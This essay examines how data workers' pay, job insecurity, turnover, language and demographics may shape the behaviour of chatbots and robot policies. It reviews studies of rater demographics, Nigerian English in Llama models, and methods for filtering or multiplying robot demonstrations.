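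Several of Alamo's workers told Miceli and Posada that knowing more about clients' products would help them do better work, though this is their opinion and not a measured effect. Clients have commercial reasons to keep their plans from competitors, but secrecy can also make data harder to get. One of Alamo's clients wanted workers to photograph their own identity documents and those of relatives, to train a system that detects forgeries. The workers were uneasy, and a manager had to reassure them without revealing much about the project, because the company had signed a confidentiality agreement.

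Some people provide training data for robots without knowing it. NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026) describes Shoba Kirubakaran, who packs aprons in a textile factory in southern India for $90 a month. She had worn a camera at work three times before NPR's reporter told her that the footage was meant to train robots. Until then, she had no reason to keep her hands in view or to show how she checks an apron for faults.

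Workers' not knowing what the recordings are for could also improve the data if the developer wants footage of ordinary work, because they may be less likely to perform for the camera. Workers who know the purpose may have mixed feelings about doing the job well. In a survey of American data workers by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 36 percent believed they were training AI to replace their own jobs. A factory could test whether not knowing helps or harms the data overall by telling a random half of its workers what the cameras are for and comparing the recordings.

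Even workers who know the purpose may not understand the instructions. Most of the Venezuelans Miceli and Posada interviewed knew little English, but two of the platforms gave instructions only in English and the third used automatic translations that contained errors. Yolima, who labeled rooms for one of the platforms, made most of her mistakes when labeling bathrooms, because the American categories for showers and taps did not match her own. In another task, the client wrote instructions for images, then added videos without updating the instructions. Such mistakes can easily become systematic, because many people read the same bad translation and misunderstand it the same way.

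The problem also affects people working in their first language. In the American survey, 87 percent of respondents said they regularly received tasks they had not been adequately trained to do. Like the survey's figures on deadlines, this only weakly supports the first premise.

### How turnover keeps a workforce inexperienced

Learning to steer a robot well takes time. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* describes logs from six operators, who needed about 12 seconds per successful item at first and about 4 seconds after five to seven weeks.

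If a company loses people as fast as it trains them, many of its recordings will come from beginners. Suppose people take six weeks to become proficient, everyone stays equally long, and the company replaces each person who leaves. Novices' share of working time is then six weeks divided by the length of stay. Suppose also that output rises steadily over the six weeks from 290 to 910 items an hour, the midpoints of the ranges in those logs, and then stays there.

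| How long people stay | Share of working time from novices | Share of items from novices | Average items per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 weeks | 46% | 36% | 767 |
| 26 weeks | 23% | 17% | 838 |
| 52 weeks | 12% | 8% | 874 |

Novices work more slowly, so their share of the items is smaller than their share of the hours. Keeping people for a year instead of 13 weeks raises output per hour by only 14 percent but cuts the novices' share of the data by more than three-quarters. A manager who looked only at output could therefore underestimate how much turnover changes the data.

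The average length of stay can also mislead. If half the recruits leave after two weeks and the other half stay for 24, the average is still 13 weeks, but novices account for 31 percent of working time, compared with 46 percent if everyone stays 13 weeks. Xiao Sun's coworkers in Shanxi, many of whom left within two weeks, would each have contributed little data. A company that loses everyone at three months has a bigger problem, because it has just paid to train them.

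The Maniformer logs are observational, and they record the number of successful items, not the quality of the recordings. They also cover people who kept going for at least five weeks, who may have learned faster than those who quit. The team did notice that novices tended to operate one part of the robot at a time, while experienced operators overlapped the movements. A success check would accept both, but a policy trained mostly on novices' recordings might learn to move the base, then the waist, then the arm. The team did not test this, but other researchers have found lower success rates in policies trained on novices' data.

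Language data may benefit from stable teams too. The engineers Miceli and Posada interviewed had bought labels from both platforms and outsourcing companies, and all said the outsourcing companies delivered better quality. They credited teams that stayed largely the same throughout a project, and managers who could pass on feedback. But outsourcing companies also charge more and supervise workers more closely, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of turnover.

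Job insecurity is only one cause of turnover. Xiao Ran quit because the grippers were heavy, a problem that a permanent contract would not have solved. Many workers on language projects, however, have no choice about when they leave.

### Closures, pay cuts and dismissals

Katya's first project at Mercor stopped two days after she started, and a supervisor canceled it a few days later. She had been saving for the deposit on an apartment. When Mercor offered another project on a Sunday evening, with an introductory call 45 minutes after signing, she accepted at once and worked until she had to sleep. According to 凤凰网, she did this because she had lost the first job so suddenly. Insecurity can therefore tire workers even without a quota, because people who don't know how long work will last have a reason to do as much as they can immediately.

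A much larger closure followed in November 2025, when Mercor ended Musen, a project for Meta that had employed some 5,000 people at its peak. Futurism's *Short Changed* cites a contractor who recalled managers saying that the client was happy and had extended the project until the end of the year. Ngo's (2025) *World’s youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts* reports that Mercor blamed "project scope changes" and then offered workers a very similar project, Nova, at $16 an hour instead of $21. Mercor called the reported information "inaccurate" without saying which details it disputed, and stressed that its work is temporary and project-based, according to Briefly's *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers*.

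This was a pay cut of 24 percent for nearly the same work. Yin, Chen and Sun's experiment, in which quality fell when pay dropped partway through a session, suggests the data may have become worse. Mercor could check by comparing work the same people did on both projects. The news reports document the loss of income but not the quality of the data or of any model trained on it.

Two months earlier, Elon Musk's company xAI had laid off at least 500 of the people who helped train its chatbot, Grok, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI lays off hundreds of data annotators* (2025). They lost access to the company's systems immediately, although xAI said it would pay them until their contracts ended or until November 30. Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees* (2025) reports that the company told them it no longer needed most of its generalist tutors, and announced publicly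 that it would expand its team of specialists tenfold. Grok's later training may therefore have relied on people with different knowledge and tastes. If its answers changed, however, it would be hard to separate the effect of the new workforce from xAI's other changes to the model.

In Kenya, the outsourcing company Sama announced 1,108 redundancies in April 2026 after Meta ended its contract with the Nairobi office. Sama said it had tried to persuade Meta to save the jobs (Kimani, 2026, *Samasource to fire 1,108 employees*). Former employees had been in legal disputes with Meta for years, alleging low wages, poor conditions and too little psychological support for people who reviewed graphic material (Kamau, 2026, *1,100 face job losses as Meta severs ties with Kenyan content moderator*). In November, Sama, citing lawsuits, told its creditors that it was closing and selling its assets (Perrigo,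 2026, *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*).

The timing of Meta's decision to end Sama's contract could discourage other workers from speaking up. About two months earlier, Sama workers had told journalists that they were seeing private and sometimes sexual footage from Meta's camera glasses, according to Ars Technica's *Meta cuts contractors who reported seeing Ray-Ban Meta users have sex* (2026). The timing does not prove that Sama lost the contract because of the complaints, but workers elsewhere who believe it did may keep quiet about problems, including mistakes in their instructions. Job insecurity could make the data worse in this way, though none of these reports shows that it happened.

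Layoffs also affect the staff who work more closely with AI developers. In December 2026, Scale AI cut dozens of jobs in the team that helps refine models for leading AI companies. Its spokesperson, Joe Osborne, said Scale was still investing in this business and reorganizing to serve its customers better (Faisal, 2026, *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring*).

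### Workers who organize

Some workers have won more secure conditions. Alamo's workers won their salaries and benefits by organizing to demand them, according to Miceli and Posada. The company also let them work from home in 2020, although the pandemic probably contributed to that decision. In the United States, AWU-CWA and TechEquity want AI companies and their contractors to let data workers bargain collectively without fear of breaching confidentiality agreements. They argue that this would also make AI systems safer, but their survey did not compare unionized and non-unionized workers' work.

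Venezuelan platform workers organize more informally, in Facebook and WhatsApp groups. Yolima said members warn each other about tasks where a software error marks correct answers as wrong. These warnings protect their accuracy scores and their accounts. But if workers have no safe way to tell the client, the faulty task stays online, and people who haven't seen the warning keep doing it.

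## Who the demonstrators are

Wages, language requirements, location and hiring tests determine who does the work. A platform that leaves a country or cuts its pay rates changes its workforce, even if everyone who stays works as before.

### Changing the people or changing how they work

Suppose a developer hires half its answer writers in Nigeria and half in the United States. Where a contraction such as "it's" is possible, the Nigerians use it 20 percent of the time and the Americans 70 percent. The rate in the whole dataset is a weighted average:

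h = Σ w_g h_g

Here w_g is group g's share of the writing, and h_g is how often that group has the habit. With these invented figures, h is 45 percent. If the developer stops hiring in Nigeria, h rises to 70 percent, although no writer has changed style. A new instruction to write informally could also raise h to 70 percent with the same writers. The finished text looks much the same in both cases, but to reverse the change, the developer would have to hire different people in the first case and rewrite the instructions in the second.

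Pay, language and hours can all affect who becomes a demonstrator, even when nobody intends them to. The $2 an hour that Instawork offers market vendors in Bengaluru would attract almost nobody in Los Angeles. Instructions written only in English favor people who read it well, and a job that requires six hours of filming a day favors people who don't have another job.

Companies select workers more deliberately when they use hiring tests. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) reviewed what five companies had published about training six families of language models. For InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI chose raters partly by how often they agreed with its researchers about which text was sensitive and which answers were better. That year, Anthropic chose the most prolific workers on Mechanical Turk without testing for agreement, hoping that a looser selection would bring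 in more varied opinions. This method favors people who work quickly or for long hours.

Hiring only applicants who agree with the researchers on a test can greatly narrow the range of tastes in a workforce. Suppose half the applicants share the researchers' taste and agree with them on 80 percent of test items, while the other half agree on 60 percent. If applicants need 15 matches out of 20, 80 percent of the first half pass, compared with 13 percent of the second. People with the researchers' taste then make up 86 percent of those hired. The test also screens out careless applicants, but a low score doesn't show whether an applicant was careless or had a different opinion.

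### The people behind the early chatbots

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through Upwork and Scale AI. According to Chalkidis, 53 percent were Southeast Asian and 17 percent American. Three-quarters were under 35, and 90 percent had a university degree. Anthropic's raters in 2022 all lived in the United States. Of these, 68 percent were white, and more than 70 percent had a degree. The volunteers who wrote the OpenAssistant conversations came from many countries, but 89 percent of those who answered a survey were men, and their median age was 26.

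These groups were small for the amount of data they produced. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) reports that the preference dataset Anthropic published contains 169,352 comparisons by 115 people, or almost 1,500 each. One person's taste can noticeably affect a dataset with so few contributors. OpenAI's researchers acknowledged that InstructGPT followed the "stated preferences of a specific group of people" and not human values in general.

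Xu and colleagues compare hiring raters to drawing a sample for a survey. They recommend that developers decide whom the raters should represent, recruit by quotas and, if necessary, give more weight to underrepresented groups. If half of a chatbot's users were 35 or older but only 10 of its 40 raters were, each older rater's choices would have to count three times as much as a younger one's. One older rater's choices, including any personal quirks, would then make up 5 percent of the total weight. Weighting also can't supply the opinions of a group that has no raters.

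In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues compared language models' answers to opinion polls with those of different groups of Americans. Models with preference training tended to share the views of liberal, well-educated people with high incomes, while models without it were closer to moderates with low incomes. The result fits a workforce of young graduates, but the researchers did not vary who the raters were. Developers also write the guidelines, choose the example answers and, in OpenAI's case, hired raters who agreed with them. The study is therefore only indirect evidence for the third premise, that training copies the raters' opinions.

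### When Scale AI's platform left Nigeria

Workers' location became a popular explanation for chatbots' style in 2024, when the Guardian suggested that chatbots had picked up "delve" from African workers. The word is more common in Nigerian English than American English. In *Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models*, Chooi (2026) looked for broader traces of Nigerian English by comparing models from before and after an abrupt change in the workforce.

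On March 7, 2024, Scale AI's data-work platform, Remotasks, cut off workers in Nigeria, Kenya and Pakistan. Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 and Llama 3.1 in July 2024. If Nigerians helped train Llama 2 but not Llama 3.1, only Llama 2 should show their influence. Chooi left out Llama 3 because Meta released it six weeks after the cutoff, so Nigerians could still have worked on it.

Chooi gave each family's models the same two standard sets of requests. One model in each family was a base model, which had only learned to continue text. The other had also gone through post-training, which includes supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization. Chooi then counted how often each pair of neighboring words occurred in the models' answers, and did the same for about 400,000 words of written Nigerian English and a much larger sample of American English.

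To compare two sets of counts, Chooi used the Jensen-Shannon distance. If P and Q are the frequencies of word pairs in two texts, and M is their average, the distance is

√[½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)]

The distance is 0 when two texts have identical word-pair frequencies and 1 when they have no word pairs in common. If one text used "it is" in 80 percent of cases and "it's" in 20 percent, and the other did the reverse, the distance would be 0.53.

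| Model | Distance from Nigerian English | Distance from US English | US distance minus Nigerian distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, base | 0.6913 | 0.7062 | 0.0149 |
| Llama 2, post-trained | 0.6946 | 0.7128 | 0.0182 |
| Llama 3.1, base | 0.6915 | 0.7064 | 0.0149 |
| Llama 3.1, post-trained | 0.7091 | 0.7224 | 0.0133 |

The gap between distances was the same for both base models. Post-training widened the gap for Llama 2 by 0.0033 and narrowed it for Llama 3.1 by 0.0016. Chooi concludes that Llama 2 moved toward Nigerian English and Llama 3.1 away from it.

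This describes the models' position relative to American English. During post-training, both models moved farther from both kinds of English, probably because chatbot answers, with their headings and numbered lists, resemble neither collection of texts. Llama 2 moved 0.0033 away from the Nigerian texts and 0.0066 away from the American ones. For Llama 3.1, the figures were 0.0176 and 0.0160. The difference that might be due to Nigerian workers is therefore small compared with the other changes from post-training.

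Among the word pairs that contributed most to the pattern, Chooi found that "it is" and "is not" were typical of both the Nigerian texts and the post-trained Llama 2, while "it's a" and "it's not" were typical of the American texts and Llama 3.1. This fits earlier research on Nigerian English, in which formal writing is a sign of education. However, in a survey at one Nigerian university, 87 percent of students said they used contractions in writing, and data workers may be about as young as those students.

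Chooi argues that if post-training simply made models more formal, Llama 3.1 would have avoided contractions too. That rules out the explanation that all post-training makes models more formal, but Meta could still have changed what it wanted, for example by asking for a friendlier tone in the later model.

The comparison has other weaknesses:

- Chooi infers that Nigerians worked on Llama 2. Meta probably used Scale AI and later bought 49 percent of it, but this doesn't show which countries' workers Scale assigned to Meta's projects.
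- The two collections of human writing differ in subject. Even the base models were closer to the Nigerian texts, although they had learned mostly from American English. The American word pairs also included "i was" and "and then", which are common in stories, while the Nigerian ones included "such as" and "should be", which are common in essays and reports. Llama 2 may have moved toward essays, whoever wrote them.
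- Other parts of the training changed. Meta reported that models had generated most of the training data for Llama 3, as Chalkidis notes. The two models also differed in size, with 13 billion parameters for Llama 2 and 8 billion for Llama 3.1.

The evidence on "delve" is inconclusive, as Chooi acknowledges. Word pairs containing it were about four times as frequent in the Nigerian collection as in the American one, but that figure is based on only five occurrences in the Nigerian texts. Post-training raised the count from 1 to 7 in Llama 2's answers and from 2 to 12 in Llama 3.1's. Llama 2 had the larger relative increase, eightfold compared with sixfold, but one more occurrence in its base model's answers would have cut that to fourfold. Llama 3.1 also used the word more often than Llama 2, even though Meta released it after Nigerians had lost access to Remotasks. Juzek and Ward's experiment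 is also inconclusive, because it found at most a slight preference for such words.

Chooi's study is a natural experiment, in which a company changed the workforce for its own reasons. It bears on both the first and third premises. The decision about location may have changed the writing or ratings that Meta collected, and models may have learned that change in training, though both steps are inferences.

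Chooi suggests a further test. Remotasks also cut off Kenya but not the Philippines, so the same shift should appear for Kenyan English but not for Philippine English. If training does make models copy workers' style, software that detects chatbot text might mistake the workers' own writing for a machine's. Chooi raises this possibility but did not test any detectors.

### Models trained on different groups' ratings

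A more direct test is to train separate models on different people's judgments. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific. Each person rated five answers on five-point scales for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, which produced 27,375 ratings.

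An older model without safety training generated the answers. The questions were about gender, and many were hostile. To vary the answers, the researchers told the model to respond, for example, as an empathetic person or as a believer in patriarchy. All participants rated answers from the same pool, so differences in topic should not explain differences between groups.

Men rated the answers 18 percent less toxic and 20.9 percent less stereotypically biased than women did. Conservatives rated them 27 percent more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44 percent more emotionally aware than white participants did. People aged 51 to 60 rated them 40.6 percent less helpful than the youngest group did. These percentages come from a regression and probably describe differences in odds, not in average scores.

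Ali and colleagues then trained separate copies of seven models on each group's ratings, using the same number of ratings per group. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the results. Models trained on women's ratings were less toxic than those trained on men's. Models showed more emotional awareness when trained on liberals' ratings than on conservatives', and when trained on white raters' ratings than on Black raters'.

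In each case, the group that had judged the original answers more leniently produced the model that scored worse. A likely reason is that training changes an answer less when the people judging it already find it considerate.

The scores also depend on the judge, GPT-4o-mini. It agreed with human experts 85 percent of the time, but it may reflect the liberal, educated outlook that Santurkar and colleagues found in other models. Conservative or Black judges might have ranked the models differently on emotional awareness. The evidence that one group's ratings produced better models is therefore weaker than the evidence that the groups' ratings produced different models.

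The researchers also kept the raters the same and changed how they used the ratings. These choices had effects that were about as large as those of demographics, or larger:

| Comparison | What GPT-4o-mini scored | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Women's or men's ratings | Toxicity | 0.035 |
| White or Black participants' ratings | Emotional awareness | 0.046 |
| Liberals' or conservatives' ratings | Emotional awareness | 0.049 |
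| Five-point or two-point scale | Toxicity | 0.044 |
| All ratings or the majority's rating | Toxicity | 0.084 |
| All ratings or only unanimous ones | Toxicity | 0.203 |

Using all ratings may work better partly because it provides more data. Each answer had about three raters, who disagreed in 85 percent of cases, so requiring unanimity would discard most answers. However, averaging each answer's ratings reduced toxicity almost as much as using them all (by 0.229 compared with 0.242), even though it left only one label per answer. Keeping the majority's rating also left one label, but reduced toxicity by only 0.158. Unlike a majority vote, an average preserves some information about a dissenting rater.

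This is experimental evidence for the third premise, because the researchers controlled whose judgments each model learned from. A company could produce the same kind of change through its hiring rules. But the raters were survey participants who judged five answers each, and the researchers did not vary their pay or deadlines. The comparison with rating scales also suggests that a developer could lose much of the benefit of a balanced workforce by taking a majority vote.

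### How little a group label says about one person

People within each group also disagreed a lot. Ali and colleagues measured agreement about toxicity on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and every group scored between 0.33 and 0.44.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, studied this variation in three datasets in which many people judged whether the same texts were offensive. They describe each judgment as the sum of three parts:

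judgment = general opinion of the text + shift for the person's demographic group + individual difference

In one dataset, no single characteristic, such as gender or age, explained more than 6.2 percent of the variation in people's judgments of the same text. In the other two, the highest figures were 1.7 and 2.6 percent. Two people from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two people from different groups.

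Even so, such a small share can matter when a company replaces one group with another. If a population consists of two equally large groups, half of all people find a text offensive, and group membership explains 6.2 percent of the variation in their judgments, then about 62 percent of one group and 38 percent of the other find the text offensive. Guessing a person's judgment from their group would be right only 62 percent of the time, but a company that switched from hiring only the first group to hiring only the second would see the majority change from "offensive" to "not offensive". If group membership explained 1.7 percent of the variation, the split would be 56.5 to 43.5. Across a whole dataset, some of these shifts may cancel out, because a group can be stricter about one text and more tolerant of another.

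Group differences are easier to see in large numbers because averaging shrinks individual differences, as it does random error, but leaves the group's shared shift unchanged. Wang and colleagues found this pattern when they gave language models the raters' demographic profiles. Instructions to reason about the profile barely changed the models' accuracy in predicting individual judgments (58.8 percent compared with 58.7), but reduced their average squared error in predicting the whole population's judgment of a text from 0.191 to 0.128.

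A developer therefore has good reason to check who is in its workforce, but little reason to assume that one Nigerian, woman or conservative can speak for the others. Wu and Bodhwani (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a review of 70 works. They recommend using demographic labels to define and audit a population, and they warn against checking only the overall average. If 80 percent of one group and 20 percent of another prefer an option, a model that swaps the two groups' preferences still matches the average of 50 percent.

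### Raters can choose only from what they see

Hiring varied raters has little effect if all the answers they compare reflect the same values. Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, showed this before collecting a new dataset called Community Alignment.

In one study, nationally representative samples totaling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India chose among four answers to everyday requests. Three of the answers differed in their values, for example by offering a grieving person religious comfort, secular advice or a balance of both. Preferences varied widely within every country. But when 21 language models answered the same requests in English, nearly all leaned toward secular values and self-expression. The models' answers covered the preferences of only 41 percent of the people.

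Developers usually create a choice for raters by having a model answer the same request several times. In a set of four answers produced this way, at least one expressed traditional values only 15 percent of the time. If each answer independently has probability p of being traditional, the chance of seeing at least one among n answers is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If four answers have a 15 percent chance of including a traditional one, each answer has about a 4 percent chance of being traditional. At that rate, a rater would need to read about 23 answers for a 60 percent chance of finding one. Zhang and colleagues reached 60 percent with only four answers by telling the model to write all four together and make them represent diverse values.

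They then tested whether this affects what a model can learn. They had a language model act as a rater that consistently preferred certain values, then fine-tuned models on its choices. Models trained on ordinary sets of answers expressed those values hardly more often than before, even when 21 different models had written the answers. Models trained on the deliberately varied sets beat the original model in roughly 70 to 90 percent of comparisons.

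This experiment shows a limit on the third premise. Raters may have a strong shared preference that training can't copy, because their choices never reveal it. A company that hired religious raters and saw no change in its chatbot might wrongly conclude that the workforce didn't matter.

Community Alignment uses the varied sets. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries, and 66 percent of the comparisons are not in English. Meta also provides a subset of 2,215 people balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. At least 10 people judged each of 2,582 requests, so researchers can study disagreement directly.

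However, the dataset can't cleanly separate nationality from pay. A data company paid the raters $28 to $90 an hour, depending on their country and education. If Indian and American raters differ in how carefully they explain their choices, the reason could be culture, schooling or pay. Meta could have isolated the effect of pay by randomly varying the rate within each country.

### Bodies and homes in robot data

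Robot demonstrations depend on the demonstrators' bodies as well as their opinions. In 2024, Tesla wanted people between 5 feet 7 inches and 5 feet 11 inches tall to record movements for Optimus because they had to fit the motion-capture suit, according to Rogelberg. They also had to be able to walk for more than seven hours a day. The height range is close to the average for American men and excludes most American women, so the suit limited who could do the job. Tesla has since switched to cameras, which may have made the height requirement unnecessary.

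Recordings of demonstrators with similar bodies are probably easier to convert into robot movements, but they are also less varied. A short person reaches up to a shelf that a tall person reaches straight ahead for, and a robot trained on only one of these movements may have trouble reaching a higher shelf.

Handedness could have a similar effect. About nine in ten people are right-handed. If they all use their preferred hand to pick up a cup directly in front of them, a policy that imitates them perfectly will use its right hand about nine times in ten. A policy that always takes the most probable action will never use its left hand, even if the robot's two arms work equally well.

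The experiments on skill, equipment and instructions did not group operators by height or handedness, so they don't show how much a real policy copies habits that come from either trait. A developer could test this for handedness by having left-handed and right-handed people record the same chores in the same room, training a separate policy on each group's recordings, and counting how often each policy used each arm.

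The rooms in the footage depend on where companies recruit. *To train robots, AI companies are paying people in India* (Hadid, 2026) reports that men and women across the country film their housework. *Sensors, head-mounted cameras, recordings* (Zhou, 2026) describes large-scale recruitment for Chinese robot companies. Other companies collect footage of chores in Los Angeles or advertise for workers in Latin America. New companies keep entering the business. In November, Memories.ai, a startup founded by former Meta researchers, launched a platform that pays gig workers for first-person videos. The company says its customers include three leading AI labs (Shao, 2026, *In the Race for Robot Training Data*).

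It is uncertain how much it matters if a robot's future home differs from the filmed ones. The FieldGen experiment gives some reason for concern, because policies trained on repetitive recordings failed in every trial. Filming in many homes would help, but those homes could still all differ from the robot's in the same way, such as in counter height.

Demonstrators recorded at their factory jobs tend to have more practice than people hired to make training videos. Shoba Kirubakaran, who packs aprons with a camera on her head, has worked in the same factory for 10 years, according to NPR. Her movements are probably far more efficient than those of someone hired last week to fold towels for a data company. If a robot trained on the factory videos outperformed one trained on the towel videos, the difference in experience could explain the result just as well as any difference in pay.

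### What developers disclose about their workers

Outsiders can rarely check who trained a model. Chalkidis searched the documents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba had released by August 2025 for answers to ten questions, including how each company hired and prepared its raters. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta gave substantial information about their early models but reported much less or nothing about later ones.

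OpenAI did not describe the raters it hired for GPT-4 and its successors. Anthropic said it worked with several data platforms on Claude 3 and Claude 4, and listed the kinds of task but not the workers' countries or backgrounds. Meta described the writing and comprehension tests it used for people who wrote Llama 2's example answers, but not how many people it hired or who they were. Google said it considered gender presentation, age and ethnicity for "certain" data projects on Gemini, but did not specify whether these included preference ratings. Alibaba's reports on its Qwen models had no information about hiring.

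Commercial secrecy is one possible reason. Chalkidis also suggests that companies now devote their reports to new abilities and rely more on model-generated data. If models produce most of the data, the makeup of the human workforce may matter less than it did in 2022. But outsiders can't tell how much less without figures for how much data still comes from people.

Community Alignment shows that a large company can publish individual ratings with information about the raters. But it is a dataset for researchers and doesn't show who rates answers for Meta's own products. Because Meta hasn't published even a list of its raters' countries for each version of Llama, Chooi had to infer from a platform's closure whether any of them were Nigerian.

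## Filtering, correcting and replacing human demonstrations

A developer can discard some of the demonstrators' recordings, alter others, or let the robot practice until it does better than the people it copied. If these methods work well enough, the finished robot will not fold slowly or grasp hastily as its demonstrators did, and the pay rule that encouraged those habits will hardly matter. This is the strongest objection to the fourth premise, that demonstrators' habits persist through later filtering and training.

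### Finding the recordings behind a robot's failures

Most quality checks examine each recording by itself. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, estimated how each recording affects the trained policy's chance of success. The direct way would be to leave out one recording, train again and compare, but 300 recordings would then require 300 more training runs. CUPID approximates the answer from a single policy:

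1. Train a policy on all the recordings and run it 100 times in simulation, or 25 times on a real robot.
2. Give each run a result R, which is 1 for a success and −1 for a failure.
3. For every action in every run, estimate how much each recording raised or lowered the probability of that action. The method calculates this from the policy's gradients, which show how its parameters would shift if one recording counted slightly more in training.
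4. Add up these influences for each run, multiply by R, and average over the runs.

Apart from a scaling factor, the result is

score of a recording = average of [R × total influence on the actions in that run]

Suppose a recording has a total influence of 3 in a successful run and 5 in a failed one. Its score is (3 − 5)/2 = −1, so giving it more weight would probably cause more failures. The developer removes the recordings with the lowest scores and trains again.

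Choosing recordings this way improved the original policy's success rate by 38 percent on average when a real robot tied a rope in a figure-eight. In another task, the robot had to pull a book off a shelf, horizontally or vertically depending on whether another book lay on top. The original policy had linked the horizontal pull to a white background and succeeded in 44 percent of trials. Filtering the recordings raised the success rate to 84 percent.

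The benefit of removing recordings depended on the task. For lifting a cube in simulation, about 15 percent of the recordings were enough for the best performance. For the square nut, removing almost any recording made the policy worse, even though some of the recordings came from the least skilled robomimic operators.

Agia and colleagues also fine-tuned π0, a general-purpose robot policy with extensive earlier training, on the filtered recordings, and it improved too. Its broad earlier training had apparently not taught it to ignore poor demonstrations. Ending training with good data does not always solve the problem either. Some of the café robot's policies still grabbed several candies after a final stage of training on expert demonstrations.

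These experiments bear on the fourth premise because the researchers changed the filtering and measured the retrained policies. They show that a developer can remove some of the harm that demonstrators do. But R records only success or failure, so a robot that takes a roundabout path to the shelf and still delivers the cup scores a 1, and the recordings that taught it the detour get credit for the success.

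### Cutting out stretches without progress

A filter can also work on a few seconds at a time, so that the developer does not have to discard a whole recording because of one fumbled grasp. In *SCIZOR*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a network to estimate which of five ranges, from under half a second to over five seconds, contains the time between two frames of a recording. The training needs no human labels, because the recordings contain the correct times.

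The network then compares the first and last frames of each two-second stretch. If the work has moved forward at the usual pace, it estimates about two seconds. If the operator paused, the frames look almost the same, and the estimate might be a quarter of a second. The score for a stretch is

time that passed − time the network estimates

which is about 0 for normal work and 1.75 for the pause. SCIZOR spreads these scores over the individual moments, combines them with the average for the whole recording, and drops every moment above a fixed threshold. It also drops near-duplicates, in which both the images and the actions closely match those of another stretch.

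SCIZOR removed 30 percent of the data for the robomimic tasks, and success rates rose by 5.4 percentage points. On a large collection from many laboratories, it removed 16 percent and success rates rose by 8.1 points. On a set of real-robot tasks whose recordings mixed a robot's own attempts with human corrections, it removed only 8 percent and the success rate rose by 32.9 points. Deleting the same amount of data at random helped much less. When the researchers examined a sample of the flagged stretches, most showed slow movement, failed grasps or pauses.

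Those are the faults one would expect from tired operators or operators paid by the minute. But SCIZOR learns what a normal pace is from the same recordings it filters. If a minimum clip length like the one at Xiao Sun's employer led all the collectors to take twice as long as necessary, the network would treat two seconds of their footage as two seconds of normal progress, and the score would be zero. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes most of the data is good. They also warn that it could misjudge tasks such as stirring food or waiting for it to cook, where useful work shows little progress.

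### What a filter cannot add

A filter gives each recorded action a weight w, which is zero if it discards the action. The ideal clone of the filtered data then chooses action a in situation s with probability

w(s, a) π(a | s) / Σ w(s, a′) π(a′ | s)

where π is the ideal clone of the original data and the sum covers every recorded action a′. If 30 of 100 demonstrators pause before a grasp, a filter that finds all 30 pauses removes the habit. If all 100 demonstrators reach for an object without looking around first, π(look | s) is zero, and zero times any weight is still zero. A real policy might carry the movement over from another task, but the filter did nothing to put it there.

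Filters can also discard behavior that a robot will need later. Agia and colleagues recorded people using a robot to tuck a recycling bin under a receptacle. Two-thirds of the demonstrations slid the bin into place, and the rest lifted it and set it down first. The trained policy always slid it. The researchers then shifted the weight inside the bin, which made sliding unreliable, and the policy failed every time.

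Two filters that used demonstration quality wrongly rated the lifting demonstrations below the sliding ones because the lifting ones varied more. These filters did not shift the balance toward lifting, so the resulting policies still slid the bin. CUPID on its own traced the failures to the sliding demonstrations, removed many of them, and raised the success rate to between 84 and 88 percent.

CUPID could do this only because the researchers had run the policy with the altered bin and a third of the demonstrations used the other method. A company that paid a bonus for short, uniform recordings might never have received the lifting demonstrations, leaving none for a filter to find.

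### A thousand demonstrations from ten

Developers can also turn a few recordings into many new ones. Mandlekar, Nasiriany and colleagues (2023) built an early system for this, *MimicGen*, at Nvidia and the University of Texas. It divides a demonstration into pieces that each concern one object, such as grasping a nut and then placing it on a peg. For a new scene, it shifts and rotates each piece to match its object's new position and orientation. If the nut lies 10 centimeters farther left, the hand's path toward it moves 10 centimeters left. The system joins the pieces with straight movements, has the robot carry out the result, and keeps the attempt if it succeeds.

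The team usually started with 10 human demonstrations per task and generated copies until 1,000 had succeeded. On the square-nut task, a policy trained on the 10 originals succeeded in 11.3 percent of trials, and one trained on the 1,000 copies succeeded in 90.7 percent. In most of the tasks where the team compared them, 200 generated demonstrations worked about as well as 200 human ones.

The team then replaced the source demonstrations with 10 from either an adequate robomimic operator or one of the worst. The policies in this table relied on camera images.

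| Source operator | Success, objects start in nearly the same place | Success, objects start in a wide area | Success, wider area and the peg also rotates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better | 90.7% | 73.3% | 49.3% |
| Adequate | 90.0% | 64.0% | 50.0% |
| Worse | 90.7% | 59.3% | 45.3% |

The gap between operators was large when people supplied all the data for this task. Here it ranges from zero to 14 points, depending on how much the objects move. Mandlekar and colleagues suggest that a large amount of data may reduce the damage from poor demonstrations.

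This is some of the best evidence against the fourth premise, because the researchers varied the operator and the difference in success rates nearly disappeared in the easiest version of the task. But the table contains only success rates, and the team did not report whether policies trained on the worse operators' data were slower or less direct. MimicGen replays a person's movement step by step, so a pause or a detour near the nut would appear in every copy made from that recording.

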